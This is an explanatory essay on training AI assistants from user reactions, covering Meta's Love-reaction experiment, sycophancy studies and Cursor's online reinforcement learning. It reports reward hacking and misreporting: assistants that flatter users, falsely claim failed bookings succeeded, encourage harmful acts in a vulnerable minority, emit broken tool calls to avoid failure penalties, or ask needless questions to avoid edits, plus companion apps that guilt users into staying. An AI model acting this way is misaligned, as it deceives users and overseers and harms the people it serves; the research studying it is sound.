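At Meta, hearts clustered in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them at the end of a conversation. A reward model trained on hearts could therefore learn when people press them as well as which responses people like. If users were equally likely to heart a response they liked in any context, counting responses without hearts as zeros would do little harm, because the best-liked responses would still get the most hearts.

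The researchers tested how much it matters that user feedback rarely comes with a second response for comparison. They took Anthropic's public dataset of paired responses, discarded one response from each pair, and trained a reward model on the rest. This model was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than one trained on the full pairs. But the dataset recorded a preference for every pair, so the test did not address users who like a response but give no feedback.

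Given one response that had received a heart and one that had not, the finished reward model scored the first higher 85% of the time. Its scores also predicted differences in hearts between language models. Han and colleagues had ten earlier models answer the same 10,000 prompts, and found a correlation of 0.95 between each model's average score and the change in hearts when Meta had tried that model on live users. They suggest that Meta could use the score to block the release of a model that would earn fewer hearts.

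A correlation of 0.95 is strong evidence that Meta can predict Love reactions, but it gives no evidence that people are better off with the models that earn more of them. A release check based on these reactions might also make sycophancy harder to fix. If engineers made an assistant less gushing and users gave it fewer Love reactions, the check would count the change as a decline in quality. Han and colleagues recommend using it only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because on its own it would mostly favor a positive tone.

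The researchers had found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since people rarely react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering unsafe examples from the training data barely helped, so the researchers kept them and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias against refusals.

### Three versions of the assistant

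Han and colleagues started from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's openly available language model. During training, the model wrote four responses to each prompt and was adjusted toward the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The scores came from three reward models, one each for Love, helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness and safety models were trained on paid raters' judgments. None of the three used the public forums that Meta had held about chatbots.

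Every version weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. The researchers added a Love weight of 0 in the version they called baseline, 0.1 in moderate and 0.3 in aggressive. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from live users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Responses with a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
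| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is small in absolute terms. For every million responses, the aggressive version received about 1,280 hearts and the baseline about 1,000. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but hearts don't measure what users thought of the aggressive version's other 998,720 responses.

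The moderate version's gain is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 19%. Han and colleagues calculated the interval as if every prompt were independent, but they had randomly assigned users, who may each have sent many prompts. A few users who give hearts freely could therefore sway the result more than the interval allows for.

The researchers put the fall in helpfulness at 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between scores matter in this kind of reward model. It estimates the chance that a rater would prefer response A to response B as

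1 / (1 + e<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>).

If the published averages are on this scale, the 0.25 gap between the baseline and the aggressive version means that a rater would choose the baseline's response about 56% of the time. The 0.07 gap for the moderate version gives about 52%. The aggressive version's loss is noticeable, but raters would still prefer many of its responses.

A lower helpfulness score may also not be bad. The score predicts the opinion of paid raters, and the argument for using hearts was that raters and users may want different things. If they do, a model that served users better could get a lower score. The increase in safety violations is harder to defend this way. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the gain of up to 28% came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety," which does not fit their figures for the aggressive version.

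### An assistant that says goodbye

After this training, the assistant's responses were more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, though they were about as long as before. The assistant also said goodbye more often, with phrases such as "bye, sending love!" In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart.

This was probably because people tend to give a heart at the end of a conversation that went well. A user might get good advice over ten messages, thank the assistant, and put a heart on its farewell. The heart was meant for the advice but was recorded as a label on the farewell, so training rewarded the model for saying farewell, even to people who were not leaving.

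When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye, and said it again each time the user typed more. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking and report seeing it only in the aggressive version. But the moderate version said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, and both versions trained on Love reactions ended their responses with a follow-up question about half as often. In one comparison of the moderate version with the baseline, the response to a user's greeting that scored higher for Love began "Hello! It was nice chatting with you" and ended by wishing the user a wonderful day.

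Another user in that comparison said their day was going badly. The baseline offered to listen and asked, "What's on your mind?" The response with the higher Love score also offered to listen, but then said that tough times are temporary and ended with a list of resources instead of a question. Some users may well prefer this, and many people are tired of assistants that end every message by asking how else they can help. But a question is useful when someone is upset or has made an unclear request, and training on Love reactions discouraged questions whether or not they were needed.

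Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. A warm tone is part of what people want in these conversations, so some of the increase may reflect a real improvement, but a heart doesn't show whether the user was responding to comfort or flattery.

### Retention as evidence

Han and colleagues' main evidence that hearts reflect lasting satisfaction is the link with retention, which is too weak to support much. The aggressive version raised the share of responses with a heart by 0.028 percentage points. If hearts cause people to stay, at a rate of 8% higher odds for every ten points, that increase would multiply the odds of staying by 1.08<sup>0.0028</sup>, a rise of about 0.02%. The researchers do not report whether people who got the versions trained on hearts stayed longer, which would have been a more direct test.

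Even a large effect on retention would not show whether users benefited, because people may return out of loneliness as well as satisfaction. Retention is also a form of engagement, so using it to validate Love reactions checks one measure of user behavior against another.

Companies also pursue retention for its own sake. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* describes a project to have customizable chatbots follow up on old conversations without being asked. According to project guidelines that Business Insider reported seeing, one purpose was to "improve re-engagement and user retention."

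Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, had trained models on engagement two years before Han and colleagues published. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) call retention "the overall metric that commercial entities will often aim to optimise." They trained reward models to predict whether a user would keep chatting and whether the user would ask the chatbot to try again. The chatbot wrote several responses, usually four, and the app showed the user the highest-scoring one. The researchers did not use reinforcement learning.

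This lengthened conversations by up to 70%. In a 30-day trial on new users, retention improved by 30% when the reward model predicted both that the user would continue and that they would not ask for another response. Two other versions in the trial ranked differently on conversation length and retention. Rewarding continuation alone made conversations 24% longer and raised retention by 12%, while rewarding only the absence of a retry made conversations 4% longer and raised retention by 25%. Neither measure captures whether users benefited from the extra conversation.

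An experiment with a close relative of Meta's model suggests that users' desire to return to an AI doesn't always match how much they benefit from it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 to vary how "relationship-seeking" it was, for example how much it showed emotion, joked and talked about itself. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults in the UK to chat with different versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

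At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than versions adjusted to be cold and formal. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. They did not find these versions more helpful, and after four weeks their emotional and social health was no better. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences companies usually train on overstate how much people will like such behavior in the long run.

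The study scheduled the conversations, so it measured whether participants wanted to return, not whether they would have done so on their own. Relationship-seeking is also broader than the cheerful tone that Meta's training produced. Still, if people can want more of an assistant while liking it less and getting no measurable benefit, a link between Love reactions and retention is a poor test of whether those reactions reflect satisfaction.

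Companion apps' replies to goodbyes are an even clearer example. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used a language model to simulate users saying goodbye to companion apps. Across five commercial apps, 37% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or other emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. A sixth app, designed for mental wellness, did this in none of 200 tests. The study does not show that training on engagement caused the difference, and Chai's app had the lowest rate of the five, at 13.5%.

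In a follow-up experiment with 1,161 people, those who got a polite farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages, while those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6. Some of the manipulative farewells worked by making people curious and others by making them angry enough to answer back, rather than by making the conversation more enjoyable. A company that measured success by the number of messages would have counted these replies as a success. Meta's assistant had the opposite fault. It ended conversations too early because it had learned from Love reactions, which people give when they are leaving.

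### A minimum for helpfulness

Han and colleagues propose to reward hearts only when a response also has a high helpfulness score. In their experiment, each reward model scored responses to its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model didn't score the unwanted farewells that the assistant gave to Love prompts. Under the proposed rule, a "bye" to someone who had just said hello would fall below the minimum helpfulness score and earn no reward for a predicted heart, but a "bye" to someone who was leaving would meet the minimum.

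The researchers left this idea for future work. It should help with the clearest failures, but it wouldn't prevent forced cheerfulness in an otherwise helpful answer. Someone would also have to decide how high to set the minimum. The helpfulness score comes from paid raters, so the rule would give the final say to the people whose priorities the method was supposed to correct.

Another team at Meta later gave up on using reactions directly in reinforcement learning. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether a user would continue the conversation. They used only the predictions of thumbs-up and continuation, and only to help select responses for the model to imitate.

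Their reasons fit what happened with Love reactions. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "have a good night" are common, and the team compared the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy. When the model asked a clarifying question, users tended to rate the concrete answer that followed instead of the question. A model trained on these ratings would learn to give a long answer when it should ask what the user meant.

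This team's stated goal was to increase engagement. It relied mainly on trained raters, whom it asked to choose the more engaging of two responses. Seven of the eight versions it released after launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, and the largest gain in how much active users engaged was 19.4%. The exception was version 12, which the team had trained too heavily toward one reward model's preferences. That reward model scored the new version's responses higher than the old version's 71% of the time, but engagement among active users fell by 2.9%.

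Replacing users' reactions with trained raters therefore solved a technical problem for Meta without changing what the company was aiming at.

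## Experiments on what users reward

Meta's A/B tests measured what users approved of, but not whether the responses they liked were accurate or helped them. Researchers can study this in experiments by giving people answers that differ mainly in how much they agree with the user, collecting ratings, and then checking the answers against the facts or asking people what they plan to do next. They can also replace the people with software that gives thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which lets them train models in ways that would be unethical to try on the public.

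### Agreement and truth in the same ratings

Approval is easiest to compare with accuracy on questions that have a right answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that five assistants often abandoned correct answers under mild pressure. When a user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to know whether human ratings had taught the assistants to do this.

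They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset in which crowd workers had picked the better response in each pair. GPT-4 compared the two responses on 23 features, such as how truthful each was, how empathetic, and how well it matched the user's views. The researchers then estimated how much each feature mattered:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub> + … + α<sub>23</sub>φ<sub>23</sub>).

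Here φ is 1 if response A has more of a feature than B, −1 if it has less, and 0 if they are equal. The weight α is the importance raters seem to give the feature, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The formula predicted raters' choices in 71.3% of pairs the researchers had held back, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters preferred. But no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points, so a rater choosing between two otherwise equal answers would pick the agreeable one at most about 56 times in 100. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, which conflicts with agreement only when the user is wrong. When Sharma and colleagues tested that case directly, people tended to prefer the response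 that corrected the user, but they sometimes chose a well-written response that confirmed the mistake.

Even a mild preference in a reward model can raise an assistant's score on every answer. Yet when Sharma and colleagues optimized responses for higher scores from Claude 2's reward model, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased, perhaps because the model also rewarded many other qualities. When they instead scored responses as if the user had explicitly asked for the truth, the top-scoring responses were more truthful than those chosen by the ordinary scores, so the reward model could evidently distinguish truthful answers better than its ordinary scores suggested.

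*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) reports a less mixed result from a narrower test. A language model commented on 300 poems, with some prompts saying that the user really liked the poem and others that the user really disliked it. The model wrote up to 32 comments for each prompt, and a reward model called UltraRM was used to select the best one. The more comments there were to choose from, the more the selected comment depended on the user's opinion of the poem.

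The two researchers then trained a small classifier to detect signs of sycophancy in the reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its output from the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × sycophancy score.

Because differences in scale make such weights hard to interpret, they chose λ so that, across different comments on the same poem, the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward. With this penalty, picking the highest-scoring of many comments made the feedback less sycophantic. The method needs no new ratings from users, but someone must decide that sycophancy is a fault and supply labeled examples of it.

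Training on preferences may not always have the effect that Papadatos and Freedman saw with UltraRM, which had learned from a mix of human and AI-generated preferences. They also worked with Starling, whose reward model had learned only from AI-generated preferences. Results from systems like Starling are therefore less direct evidence of what human approval does.

### Advice about quarrels

Many questions people ask an assistant, such as who was right in a fight with a sister, have no established correct answer, and the person asking has a stake in the reply.

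In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied advice of this kind. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The test cases included 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole," where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

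The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of the cases. A person had hung their trash on a tree in a park with no trash cans. The top-voted human reply said the lack of cans meant visitors should take their trash home. GPT-4o told the person, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable," and called it unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

Cheng and colleagues report that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points, averaged from gaps of 48, 51 and 47 on three sets of prompts. A relative increase would make no sense for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero by construction. On that reading, the models endorsed the user's action in about 87% of ordinary requests for advice, compared with 39% for people. The rate counts only responses that clearly took a side, which a typical model did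 for 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, so it leaves out the many answers that hedged.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum, in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants didn't know the community's verdict. They read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behavior or criticized it, wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and answered questions on seven-point scales. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do.

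| Effect of the sycophantic version, in points | Written dilemmas, tone varied | Written dilemmas, source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

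Repairing the relationship could mean apologizing, taking the initiative to improve the situation, or changing one's own behavior. Participants also wrote letters to the other person. In these letters, 75% of those who got criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got validation. Yet participants rated the validating responses higher and had more trust in the competence and integrity of the model that gave them.

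The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, and the difference in rated quality was modest. A rough calculation from the published margin of error suggests that if one person were picked at random from each group in the live chat, the person with the sycophantic chatbot would have given the higher rating about 59 times in 100. That is close to the mild preference for agreement in the crowd workers' data. Many people evidently value a response that criticizes them. But a company training on such ratings would still consistently push its model toward validating users, and the ratings would come from people whose judgment the validation had altered.

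It is harder to establish how much harm this does. Only the written dilemmas have an outside standard, the Reddit verdict, and it reflects one community's norms. Some participants in the live chats may have been in the right, and someone whose partner mistreats them may be better off apologizing less. The live experiment shows that a chatbot can change how people see a quarrel and that they prefer one that takes their side, but it can't show that they were wrong.

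The experiments also had no neutral chatbot for comparison. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral answers as tacit approval, so they compared validation with disapproval. The gap in willingness to apologize could arise because validation made people more stubborn or because criticism made them more contrite. The gap matters to a company choosing between the two kinds of response, whatever its cause. The cause matters more to a claim that sycophantic AI leaves people worse off than no advice at all, which the experiments did not test.

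### What users notice

Participants in these experiments mostly couldn't tell when an assistant was flattering them, so they couldn't reliably discount its praise or mark it down. They often called sycophantic models "objective," "fair" or "honest," and in one experiment the people who saw the adviser as more objective were also more strongly influenced. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three other experiments with a similar pattern. Participants viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. The sycophantic chatbots also raised people's opinions of themselves on several desirable traits.

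A user who thinks a flattering answer is impartial may sincerely give it a thumbs-up. The rating then reflects a belief about the answer that the answer itself helped to form.

Cheng and colleagues tested two changes that might have made people more wary of the advice. They wrote some responses in a neutral, machine-like style and others in a warm, human one, but the style made no significant difference to how much the advice changed people's judgments. They also told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the advice less and rated it lower when they were told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. The sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their influence, and neither a neutral tone nor an AI label would supply that point of view.

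The problem extends beyond quarrels to technical work. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Most didn't notice the sycophancy, and many attributed the differences they did notice to how they had asked their questions. One participant said the less sycophantic chatbot warned about mistakes while the other "just validated my ideas," but added that the wording of the questions might have caused this.

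In another case, the chatbot correctly said that a statistical model was overfitting, which means fitting its examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. The participant was sure that a model with only six features could not overfit, kept that belief, and rated the chatbot's reliability low for contradicting it. The researchers class this as relying too little on the chatbot. If a company collected that rating as feedback, it would count against the chatbot's correct answer.

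### Enjoyment and learning

Braden Hall and William Hart tested whether disagreement can be useful even when it is unpleasant, in an experiment with 438 people that *Computers in Human Behavior* published online in October 2026. According to Lee's Korean essay *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), each participant chose a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default settings.

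People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and developed their thoughts in more depth, which Hall and Hart took as a sign that they were thinking harder.

This experiment contrasts enjoyment and benefit more directly than Cheng and colleagues do, but its evidence of benefit is weak. Participants judged their own learning, and people can feel they have learned a lot without remembering or using any of it. Longer messages could mean that people were thinking more deeply or that they were defending themselves. Lee points out that the experiment did not measure whether anyone made a better decision, and that it covered one conversation on one kind of topic. Lee reports the direction of the differences but not their size.

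The default chatbot was close to the validating one in how much people liked it, how much they enjoyed the conversation and how hard they seemed to think. A company that released it could therefore get the effects of validation without intending to flatter users. Instructions can change what models write, though. Lee also describes a simulation by Lorenzo de la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti at Georgia Tech, who ran 1,280 conversations between eight AI models and simulated users with delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut the number of answers that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%. No real patients took part, so the simulation doesn't show that the change would help people who are ill.

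People act on this sort of advice. Lee cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, of whom 44.1% had consulted it about their mental health or for psychological counseling. Of those, 17.8% said they had made a major decision, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, on its advice. The survey doesn't show how many of these decisions were bad, or how many people had already made up their minds and wanted agreement.

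Users may give a challenging chatbot a low rating for reasons other than avoiding the truth, such as its tone. Participants in *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of how people react to different styles of chatbot feedback, called a challenging chatbot "snarky," "crass" and "rude." One found it strange that the chatbot questioned a decision not to vote. Another said that offering better choices was fine, but "offering them with that attitude was new." Some felt guilt that led to discomfort rather than reflection, and others doubted the chatbot's competence because of how it spoke.

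Some of these complaints are about manners, and a company could address them without making the chatbot more agreeable. The objection about voting is more fundamental, because users can reasonably ask why an assistant should question a choice that is theirs to make. A thumbs-down doesn't record any of these reasons. It also doesn't settle whether the company should give priority to a user's wish for comfort or to the same user's later wish for a franker answer.

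### Training on simulated thumbs

None of these experiments on people trained a model on the ratings it collected. In 2024, the year before OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT‑4o, Williams and colleagues trained one on ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small version of Llama 3 that had already gone through safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by a second model, which rated its responses thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the first model toward the responses that got a thumbs-up and used the new version in the next round.

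The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a good or bad label for each response, so it suits the feedback that companies get from ordinary chats. The researchers used it in four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations. Conversations lasted only one or two turns.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as drug use or theft | Encourage it |
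| Booking | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | A good experience after trying something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | Agreement with their opinions | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as it continued. Nobody instructed the model to lie about bookings, but responses that hid a booking error earned more approval. In some conversations, the model asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York given the weather.

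The researchers got similar results with several versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so the problem was not limited to one small model. Standard tests did not reliably reveal the behavior, and added safety training did not reliably remove it.

### A minority that averages hide

Users of a therapy chatbot probably don't all reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues split the simulated users in that setting into two groups. Most were independent and gave good ratings to sound advice. A minority were gillible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and rewarded harmful validation. Each conversation began with background that gave the model hints about which kind of user it was talking to.

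Even when the vulnerable group was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened whether the background described those users as gullible or distinguished them in some other way, because training favored any cue that predicted which response would earn approval.

The average rating hides this. Suppose, hypothetically, that 98% of users give sound advice a thumbs-up 70% of the time and harmful validation a thumbs-up 20% of the time. The other 2% give sound advice a thumbs-up 30% of the time and harmful validation 90%.

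| Model's behavior (illustration) | Approval among the 98% | Approval among the 2% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 70% | 30% | 69.2% |
| Harmful validation for everyone | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Harmful validation for the 2% only | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |

The average protects people from a model that harms everyone. But the model that singles out the vulnerable group scores highest, so training that maximizes approval will move toward it if the model can tell the groups apart. An A/B test would record a gain of 1.2 points. Breaking the ratings down by group would be even more misleading, because approval among vulnerable users would rise from 30% to 90% and look like the company's greatest success.

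Someone who read the conversations would have a better chance of catching harmful responses than someone who only counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a random sample of 100 conversations, about two would come from the vulnerable group, and encouragement to use drugs is easy to recognize. A false report of a successful booking is harder to spot unless the reader can also see the error message that the user never saw.

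Williams and colleagues point out that this behavior has the same structure as personalization, which companies offer as a benefit. A good assistant might comfort one person and speak bluntly to another because it has learned what each needs, and approval rises in that case too. To tell helpful adaptation from exploitation, a company needs evidence about what happened to the user, or a rule about what the assistant may not do to anyone, even someone who likes it.

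### From simulated users to real ones

Williams and colleagues chose how the vulnerable users in this experiment would react and set their share of the population at 2%. The results show what training can do with such users if they exist, but not how many real people resemble them. The advice setting is especially artificial, because the simulated users enjoyed the harmful thing they tried and then rated the chatbot while still in a good mood. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

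Some of the assumptions are easier to accept. An assistant that conceals a failure can fool any user, so the booking result doesn't depend on a gullible minority. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that many ordinary people give better ratings to validation, although approving of a chatbot that takes their side in a quarrel is very different from rewarding one that encourages them to steal. Real human raters are generally harder to game than users, but Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, released at about the same time as their own, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead such raters on factual and coding questions.

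The short conversations also can't show how users' preferences change over time. Validation might lose its appeal after a month, or a frank assistant might earn its users' trust. In the four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the extra appeal of the relationship-seeking versions faded while interest in AI companionship grew, so fading enjoyment may not be enough to protect people. Williams and colleagues tried training the model over conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was too unstable to show whether manipulation would get worse when the model had longer to influence a user.

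Meta's experiment with Love reactions comes closest to a test on real users. The clearest fault Han and colleagues found was that the assistant said goodbye too often, which is much milder than anything in the simulations. One likely reason is that Meta's training also rewarded helpfulness and safety, whereas Williams and colleagues' main experiments rewarded only approval. But the figures Han and colleagues published for each version are averages, which would look much the same if the assistant had learned to treat one user in fifty differently.

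## Cursor's training on what programmers keep

Programming suits learning from raw user feedback because a programmer can often find out within minutes whether an answer works, and praise does not make broken code run. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, trains its models on what programmers do with the code it gives them. SpaceX has since bought the company, as Cursor (2026) announced in August, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that the product is now called Grok Build.

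### Rewarding accepted suggestions

Cursor first used this kind of training on Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model behind it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

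0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other places in the code. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers doing the same amount of work would have accepted about as many suggestions as before and ignored fewer unwanted ones.

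This signal covers far more of a model's behavior than Meta's rare Love reactions. Users accept or reject every suggestion Tab shows, so the signal includes people who would never press a feedback button. But Cursor's staff chose the 25% threshold, which meant deciding how many unwanted suggestions one useful suggestion is worth (three, in the simplified version). They could not have learned this from records of what users accepted.

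### A new version every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), described a similar method for Composer, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project. Composer learns mainly from simulated coding tasks, but training on real sessions avoids two problems with simulation. The simulated tasks reproduce a programmer's computer well, but the programmer is much harder to simulate. According to Cursor researcher Federico Cassano in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a model can also sometimes detect that its environment is fake.

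Each cycle has five steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer.
2. Software turns these responses into rewards.
3. The training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behavior more likely.
4. The company runs the new version on fixed tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
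5. If the results are good, users get the new version and the cycle starts again.

The whole process takes about five hours. Speed matters because the rewards are based on the behavior of a specific version of the model. If engineers trained on older data, they might correct habits the model no longer has, and would be more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the signal is so noisy that each update needs a large batch.

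Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test and published three results.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Cursor reported these figures itself and does not say how long an edit must last to count as persisting, how many people took part, or how large the margins of error are. If the changes are relative and 80 of every 100 edits persisted before, about 82 would persist afterwards. That gain is modest, but a company that can repeat the cycle several times a day may accumulate many of them.

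A kept edit is better evidence of quality than a heart reaction, because a programmer who keeps bad code usually has to deal with it later. According to ZenML's summary of a discussion among Cursor's team members, the team has considered signals such as accepted edits, code that "sticks around," switching to another model and leaving the product. The team was wary of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because they overrepresent people who like to click. However, Cursor doesn't publish its full reward. If the reward includes whether code is kept and whether users send dissatisfied follow-ups, the A/B test mainly confirms that training improved the measures it targeted. Someone would have to inspect the code separately to establish that it had improved.

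### Two ways to avoid a bad score

At least twice, Composer found a way to protect its score by doing less of what users had asked for.

To read a file or run a command, Composer issues a tool call, an instruction in a fixed format that the editor carries out. Cursor's engineers originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided the negative reward for failing.

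Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt earns an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A broken call drops out of the training data, which amounts to a score of zero, so it is the better choice whenever the chance of success is below half. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing. That makes sense for Tab because a poor suggestion interrupts someone who did not ask for it, but a person who asks Composer to fix a bug wants an attempt.

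The engineers fixed the fault by counting broken tool calls as negative examples. Cursor describes a more precise remedy for a later version, Composer 2.5, because one error among hundreds of calls barely changes the final reward. The training software inserts a hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and moves the model toward the response that the hint makes more likely.

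The other reward hack involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave it a reason to stop asking, and without intervention the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Staff noticed the decline while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

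Both habits were successful if judged by the reward alone. Cursor's staff recognized them as faults because they independently thought a coding assistant should attempt the task and ask questions only when the request is unclear. Training on Love reactions had the opposite effect at Meta, where the assistant asked too few questions. Neither company could have determined the right number of questions from its users' reactions.

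Staff standards also play a large part in the rest of Composer's training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes extra rewards for coding style and communication, and a penalty for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. Engineers watch for new bad habits, such as filling code comments with long reasoning, and add rewards to correct them. Separate tests check code quality, how the model handles ambiguous requests, and whether it leaves the code alone when someone only asks a question.

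### When users can catch a fault

Jackson and colleagues concede that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because a model can exploit a flaw at any step from collecting data to computing the final reward. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a cheating model just gets a higher score, while real users trying to get work done "are less forgiving." If the reward "truly captures what users want," they add, a model that earns more of it is better by definition.

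Both hacks still arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted. The needless questions may well have annoyed users, but that did not stop Composer from asking more. Live use did give the staff something to monitor, and the short cycle let them release a fix quickly. Real-time training is therefore good at exposing faults that someone is looking for.

The argument works best when the user sees the result, can check it, and feels its consequences soon. If Composer writes a function that sorts dates in the wrong order, the programmer can run it, see the mistake and delete the edit, however confidently Composer explained it. Someone who gets advice about a quarrel, or a false report of a successful booking, can't check it that quickly.

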